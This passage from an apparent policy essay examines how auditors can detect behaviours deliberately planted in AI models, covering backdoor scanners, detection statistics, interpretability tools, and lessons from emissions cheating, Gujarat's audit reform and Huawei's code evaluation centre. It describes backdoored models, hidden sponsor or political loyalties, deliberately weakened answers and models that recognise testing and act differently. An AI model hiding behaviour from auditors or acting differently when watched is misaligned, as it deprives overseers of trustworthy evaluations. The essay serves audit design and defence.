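The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors, or 88 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 25 per cent. In the other six models with backdoors, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner found five.

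These rates may not hold for other backdoors. Two earlier scanners performed worse on Microsoft's test models than their own papers had reported. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's method on a different kind of backdoor, and only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to it. Microsoft says that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss other types of backdoor and is not a "silver bullet".

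A secret loyalty planted in a model is usually harder to find than a fixed sentence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits were poor at detecting narrow loyalties and that inspecting the training data worked better.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction f of ordinary use, and that an auditor tests the model with n requests drawn at random from that use. Each request misses the behaviour with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

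1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.03 per cent, Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, the formula gives:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

If a rare behaviour appears in a fraction f of requests, an auditor needs roughly 3/f test requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Ten thousand requests is not many for an AI model, but finding a behaviour that appears once in a million requests would take about three million.

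The auditor must also recognise the behaviour when it appears, which is hard if the behaviour is only a mediocre answer or a slightly slanted recommendation. In the experiment with sponsored books, only 14.6 per cent of readers noticed a chatbot's hidden bias. An auditor who recognised planted behaviour at that rate would need about 68,000 tests instead of 10,000.

Random testing is a poor choice if the auditor has any idea where to look. Fable 5's limits applied to requests about building frontier models, so a few dozen questions on that subject would have triggered them far sooner than thousands of ordinary ones. But if the trigger is a password that never appears in the auditor's sample, no number of tests will reveal the behaviour. The formula also holds only if the model behaves the same way in the audit as in ordinary use, which a defeat device is designed to prevent.

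### What is a clean result worth?

If 50 of 1,000 models contain a planted behaviour, then before any audit a model picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of containing one. An audit that detects 30 per cent of planted behaviours and never flags a model without one would catch 15 of the 50 and miss 35. In total, 985 models would pass, so the chance that a passing model contains a planted behaviour would be 35 ÷ 985, or about 3.6 per cent.

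A better audit lowers the suspicion much further. The table uses detection rates from the experiments above and again assumes no false alarms.

| Share of planted behaviours the audit catches | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 22%, the hardest models in AuditBench | 3.9% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 58%, the best tool in AuditBench | 2.2% |
| 88%, Microsoft's scanner on fixed responses | 0.6% |

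False alarms make a clean result even less informative. If the audit that catches 30 per cent of models with planted behaviour also flags 20 per cent of those without it, passing lowers the probability that a model has planted behaviour only to 4.4 per cent. Failing raises it only to about 7 per cent, because just 15 of the 205 flagged models would have planted behaviour. An audit that flagged both kinds of model equally often would provide no information.

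If a second audit with the same 30 per cent detection rate and no false alarms also found nothing, the suspicion would fall from 3.6 to 2.5 per cent. This assumes that the second audit's chance of catching a behaviour does not depend on what the first missed. If both audits miss the same behaviours, the second does not lower the suspicion at all.

Similarly, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team is optimistic that looking inside models can "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

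### What inside access and records add

*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a tool that turns activations into readable sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

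Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors with the tool identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the training data. Auditors with other interpretability tools did so in less than 3 per cent.

The tool can also help show whether a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the tool's descriptions contained signs of this suspicion in 16 per cent of cases, compared with below 1 per cent in real conversations. Claude never mentioned the suspicion during the test, so an auditor who relied on what it wrote would have missed it. The descriptions can be wrong, and they sometimes include details that are not in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks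 them with other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation.

Other white-box tools have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the condition that triggers it. Their methods succeeded on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical test models and found that white-box tools helped auditors identify racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to identify. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose outputs readily stated their bias.

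Developers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. He does not think that tools that translate activations into text are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

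Lindsey also expects black-box methods to become less effective, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The day before, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute had similarly warned that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade.

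Training records can show whether anyone meant to plant the behaviour, which black-box tests and activations cannot. A dated record of who added which data, and why, could settle the open cases of Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 if nobody had deleted parts of it, as employees did at Volkswagen and Practice Fusion.

### From test models to real ones

Test models may be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A behaviour that arises more gradually could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also finds it unclear whether the benefits of auditing tools carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

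That objection is weaker for planted behaviour, because a real culprit would also train the model on purpose. Taylor and colleagues consider their models representative of those a malicious developer would make to fool evaluators. But such a developer would have more time and money than the researchers did, and could try the published auditing tools on the model before releasing it.

The auditing agent in AuditBench had an easier task than a real auditor. It knew that each model contained a planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide which of ten suspicions to believe. Real models also have many accidental quirks, including preferences for their own developers, and each can cause a false alarm.

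On the other hand, the auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, and a stronger agent would probably use the same tools better. The test models were also small, with at most 70 billion weights in AuditBench and 14 billion in Microsoft's experiment, so neither result shows how well the tools would work on a frontier model.

No published experiment measures the chance of catching a planted behaviour in a frontier model, so the detection rate in the second calculation is a judgement. Microsoft's 88 per cent is a reasonable upper estimate for a simple backdoor with a fixed response when auditors have access to the weights. Even 30 per cent is probably too high for a narrow loyalty when auditors can examine the model only from outside.

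## How should audits be designed?

Current tools will probably miss many planted behaviours, so auditors need more than better scanners. Regulators of cars, factories and telephone networks had a similar problem, because the companies they inspected knew far more about the products than the regulators did. They responded by changing where tests took place, what companies had to declare, who paid the auditors and what the auditors could see. The effects of some of these reforms have been measured, though none involved AI.

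### Testing in real use

European regulators used to approve cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a gentle and widely known sequence of speeds. A more demanding laboratory test would probably not have been enough to reveal how much diesel cars emitted on the road. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOX emissions of diesel cars in Europe?* found that diesel cars exceeded their nitrogen oxide (NOx) limits on the road by a median of 266 per cent. The official test's gentle driving and mild temperatures left much of this excess unexplained. When approval authorities drove the official sequence on a road instead of on rollers, diesel cars' NOx emissions averaged about 4.5 times the limit, while petrol cars showed no such gap.

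The EU therefore moved part of the test onto the road. A technician fits portable measuring equipment to the car and drives it in ordinary traffic, so the software has no fixed sequence of speeds to recognise. The EU phased in the test (ICCT 2016). From January 2016 regulators only monitored the results for new types of diesel car. From September 2017 new types had to emit no more than 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the EU planned to lower this to 1.5 times by January 2020.

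Emissions then fell considerably. TU Dresden (2025), which used roadside measurements of cars across Europe from 2013 to 2023, concludes that the road test finally brought diesel cars' NOx emissions into line with requirements. Before that, emissions from new diesels had long been rising even as the limits became stricter. In roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow in 2021, diesels approved under the new rule emitted 60 per cent less NOx on average, but most still emitted too much. The road test may not be the only cause of the fall, since manufacturers had also seen what the scandal cost Volkswagen.

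The new road test covers only certain temperatures and driving styles. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test* measured emissions outside those conditions. In hard driving, three diesels approved under the road test emitted a median of 318 milligrams per kilometre. That was about half the figure for seven older diesels, but almost four times the laboratory limit. Hard driving raises emissions in any engine, and three cars is a small sample, but the result suggests that manufacturers still control pollution best under the conditions that regulators test.

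Regulators also began to test more cars after approval. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test their cars in additional ways, and this programme exposed Fiat Chrysler's diesels. Since September 2020, EU law has required national authorities to check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. The effect of these checks is hard to separate from that of the road test. But without the checks, a manufacturer could pass once and then change the software, as Volkswagen did when it refined its defeat device during maintenance.

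An AI audit that followed this example would take its questions from real use and send them through ordinary customer accounts. It would continue after release, at times the developer did not know in advance. These measures should make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, which Claude sometimes seemed to do in Anthropic's experiments.

An auditor's choice of accounts matters as much as the choice of questions. Uber identified inspectors partly by their payment cards, and Honey treated new accounts as possible testers, so an auditor who signs up the day before an audit with an official e-mail address may see a special version of the product. Because real conversations contain private information, auditors could use ones that volunteers have donated, although volunteers may not be typical users.

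### A duty to declare

The American rule that Volkswagen broke requires manufacturers to describe and justify every function that adjusts the pollution controls, whether or not the function is harmful. Manufacturers therefore cannot leave out a function just because they consider it harmless.

Volkswagen's record shows the value and the weakness of this rule. In 1973 the company failed to disclose two temperature switches. When it declared them in its application for the following model year, the EPA rejected them and Volkswagen removed them. Three decades later, Volkswagen left its test-detecting software out of its applications, and the EPA approved the cars.

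A duty to declare functions doesn't stop a determined liar, but it makes the lie easier to punish, because regulators can act against an undeclared function without first proving that it was meant to cheat a test. The 2024 Cummins settlement, for example, covered engines with undisclosed functions as well as those with alleged defeat devices. Nobody knows how many functions this duty has prevented, because a design that engineers drop before applying for approval leaves no public trace.

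The equivalent for AI would be a list of every condition under which a developer has deliberately made its model behave differently. It should cover the system prompt and the surrounding software as well as the weights. Three of the known cases would have produced entries like these:

| Condition | Change | Reason given | Visible in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request about building frontier models (Claude Fable 5) | weaker answers | avoiding help to developers without adequate safeguards | no, until Anthropic changed it |
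| Chinese time zone or server address (Claude Code) | hidden signal to Anthropic | detecting resellers and copying | no |
| Question about who spreads misinformation (Grok) | sources critical of Musk and Trump ignored | an employee thought it would help | no, but users could read the system prompt |

The list would be most useful when an auditor finds something odd. A model's behaviour varies by accident between subjects, languages and users in more ways than any developer could list. But if a developer had deliberately introduced a difference and not listed it, the omission would itself be a violation, and nobody would have to prove that the difference harmed anyone. The developer also couldn't later describe it as an ordinary product decision that had not seemed worth mentioning.

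Someone would have to sign a statement that the list is complete. A single signatory might not know about a hidden function, as may have been the case at Volkswagen, so it would be better to require written confirmation from each team that trains the model, writes its instructions or builds the software around it. An engineer who would keep quiet about a hidden function may be less willing to sign a false statement.

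### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on how to design audits. Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The rules were strict. Auditors needed a certificate, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

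Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
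- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The results from the old system were largely made up. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

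The table compares the two systems across all the pollutants. The last row assumes that auditors made mistakes only in the factories' favour.

| | Factory chooses and pays | Random assignment and common fund |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that really met the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as meeting it | 85% | 67% |
| Reported passes that were false | about 34% | about 8% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved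 its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes work better together. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and repeat measurements do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find work. The changes also did not end cheating. In the reformed group, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat measurements.

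For AI, developers could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign the auditors. Checking an audit by repeating it is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney again with standard equipment. If two auditors of an AI model find nothing, both may have missed the same behaviour.

A regulator could instead test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. AI researchers already build models with planted behaviours, so a regulator could occasionally give an auditor either one of these or a clean model, without revealing which. This would measure both missed behaviours and false alarms, and an auditor who had skipped the work would risk being caught. Such tests would not help an honest auditor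 find something that present tools cannot detect.

### Does the inspected code match the product?

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Its staff examine the source code of Huawei equipment used in British networks. They report weaknesses to the government, the network operators and Huawei, which owns the centre.

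This ownership created the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, so the government added safeguards. Staff at Huawei's evaluation centre need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approves the evaluation centre's work programme, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audits the evaluation centre's independence every year. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the results.

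The audits found no major problem with the centre's independence, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

The centre's main difficulty was knowing whether it had inspected the right code. Programmers write source code, and a *build* process turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads a different version of the code from the one the network runs learns little about the network. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes the solution, a build that gives an equivalent result every time. An outsider can then repeat the build and compare the result with the product.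 Such builds are hard to produce for large systems because the build tools, the computer they run on and the program itself can all introduce differences.

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei's builds were not repeatable and that the company had originally sent the centre only a subset of the source code. Huawei delivered the code again, and every new package contained more than the original. A year later the board traced the remaining problem with the builds to poor engineering. Huawei's build computers still contained files from earlier builds, and some of the tools were out of date or gave varying results.

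The board could therefore offer only "limited assurance" about equipment already in British networks. By its next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) could confirm a match for eight product builds, but each had required special work, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep doing it. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the centre had read the right code, not whether the code was safe.

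The centre did improve security in other ways. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, and the board considered Huawei's defects fairly well understood in Britain as a result. None of the published reports documents a planted backdoor. This could mean there was none, the inspections deterred Huawei from adding one, or the centre missed one.

AI auditors similarly need proof that the model they examined is the one customers receive. This is much easier to prove for model weights than for Huawei's software, because auditors can compare checksums. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers regularly check the model they are running against a recorded checksum, ideally using hardware that enforces the check. They also want an independent party to verify the match before release.

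But checking the weights alone would probably have revealed none of the four known deliberate AI cases, since as far as anyone knows none of them involved changing the weights. The record has to cover everything that shapes an answer, including the instructions, the filters and the rules that send some requests to a different model. It also has to cover every version on sale. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of a single Huawei base station because Britain's four operators did not all use the same version.

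Confirming how the weights were produced is much harder. The equivalent of rebuilding Huawei's software would be to repeat the model's training and get the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that training does not normally give identical results twice, and that saving the model's state at every step would take too much storage. For now, an auditor can establish which model a company is running, but not whether the company trained it as described.

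### People and records

Employees often know about the hidden behaviour an auditor is looking for, but protecting them from retaliation may not be enough to make them report it. Research by Dyck and colleagues on corporate fraud suggests that rewards work better, so an AI law could offer employees a share of any penalty. Reports should also go to someone outside the company, because Volkswagen's engineers complained about the software to managers who then approved it.

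Requiring a second person's approval would help against lone insiders, such as those xAI blamed for the changes to Grok's instructions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to training data and any model release, and that the company's systems enforce this rule. Such a rule might have stopped Eddie Tipton, who rigged lottery software alone. It would have made little difference at Volkswagen, where several people approved the defeat device.

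Banerjee and Aarne also suggest separating the teams that filter training data, to keep insiders from knowing the whole process. They accept that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand it all. When a company's leaders are behind the hidden behaviour, separation could do more harm than good, because it lets employees contribute without knowing what the company is hiding, as happened at Crypto AG.

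Good records help investigators when the people who know won't talk. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes a checksum of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to alter every later one to hide the change. If an outsider keeps a copy of the latest checksum, the company cannot rewrite the log unnoticed. For an AI model, the log should record each change to the training data and system prompt, with the date, the reason and who approved it. Banerjee and Aarne would also record where each piece of data came from, including which model wrote any AI-generated text.

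A log like this would have exposed gaps like those the deleted files left at Volkswagen and Practice Fusion. It can't stop someone from entering a false reason or never recording a change. Publishing system prompts is an easier measure for the part of a model that people can read, because outsiders can save each version and compare them.

### What present laws require

The main laws for frontier AI contain some of these measures, but none was designed mainly to find planted behaviour.

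| Law or code | Start | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | published July 2025, voluntary | description of intended behaviour, outside evaluation, monitoring after release, protection against retaliation, record keeping |

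SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for employees and to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by their own staff. The second requirement does not cover changes that senior management has authorised. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any.

According to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million. That is small for the companies that have to publish a framework, which all have annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If the developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, the arrangement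 will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a duty to declare the conditions under which a model is deliberately made to behave differently. Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on how they intend a model to behave, including its system prompt and the subjects it should refuse. This is less than a full list of those conditions, since a model can give weaker answers without refusing. Signatories also agree to check training data for signs of tampering and to let outside evaluators examine their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

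None of the four is known to require random assignment of auditors or independent proof that the audited model is the one on sale. Their scope is also a problem. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It probably wouldn't protect an employee who reported that a chatbot secretly favoured a sponsor. The EU code covers large-scale manipulation, so it might apply to a secret political loyalty, but probably not to ordinary commercial favouritism.

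### Cost and secrecy

HCSEC's size gives a rough idea of how many people inside access requires. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, or about one per employee (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). If ten AI developers each had a centre of that size, they would need nearly 400 specialists in total. Developers that spend billions on computing could afford them, but there may not be enough qualified people. HCSEC had trouble finding candidates with both the skills and the security clearance.

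Audits of AI models would also need to be frequent. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant product at least every two years, but many AI models are obsolete long before that. More frequent audits would have to rely on automated tests, with a deeper inspection when a developer makes a major change. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of the security measures they propose would slow developers down, and that companies will resist them unless they become easier to use.

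Developers also have good reasons to keep their weights, training data and fraud checks secret. Huawei had similar concerns about its source code, and its headquarters approved HCSEC's building as secure enough to hold all of it. AI developers could let auditors work in a similarly secure building, and could declare sensitive conditions to the regulator in confidence.

But confidentiality can also protect the regulator from criticism. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual report on HCSEC since 2021. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has since replaced the board's work with internal arrangements. Outsiders can no longer tell whether the problems the board described still exist. A law on AI audits should therefore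 require the auditor to publish at least what it had access to, what it could not verify and whether it found an undeclared condition.

### Can auditors stay independent?

Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they depend on a few developers for access and often for money. Their staff may also hope to work for one of those developers later. A common fund would end direct payment by developers, but auditors would still need access and their staff might still want jobs. This is another reason to test auditors with models whose planted behaviour the regulator already knows.

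Governments can't be treated as neutral either. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that every American institution that can now evaluate frontier models for the government belongs to the executive branch. They expect these agencies to check models carefully for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the administration itself. The executive branch can also put pressure on developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers worth up to $200 million each. A company might even bias its model without being asked, hoping for faster approval or a better contract.

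One proposal is for Congress to create its own technical team to test the models that government offices use. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial versions, since many officials use the same ones as the public. Dillingham and colleagues argue that developers might welcome outside testing, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could reply that outsiders would find it. That reply is only as convincing as the audits, and outsiders who can only put questions to a model are likely to miss a narrow loyalty. Testing the commercial version also wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted only in a special version for the military or the intelligence services.

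The older cases support the concern about governments. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, for example, misled the police about who was behind Crypto AG. Even HCSEC's reporting rules make a conflict of interest possible. The centre normally tells Huawei about a weakness at the same time as it tells the government, but if the weakness is of national significance, Huawei may have to wait for the full details, as it did in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave a sensible reason for the delay, which is that British networks need time to protect themselves. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which could also use an unrepaired weakness in equipment that Huawei sells around the world for its own purposes.

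Auditors from a legislature, an intelligence agency and another country would each have different loyalties. If two such teams examined the same model separately and each published its findings, a government that wanted to keep a behaviour hidden would have to influence both.
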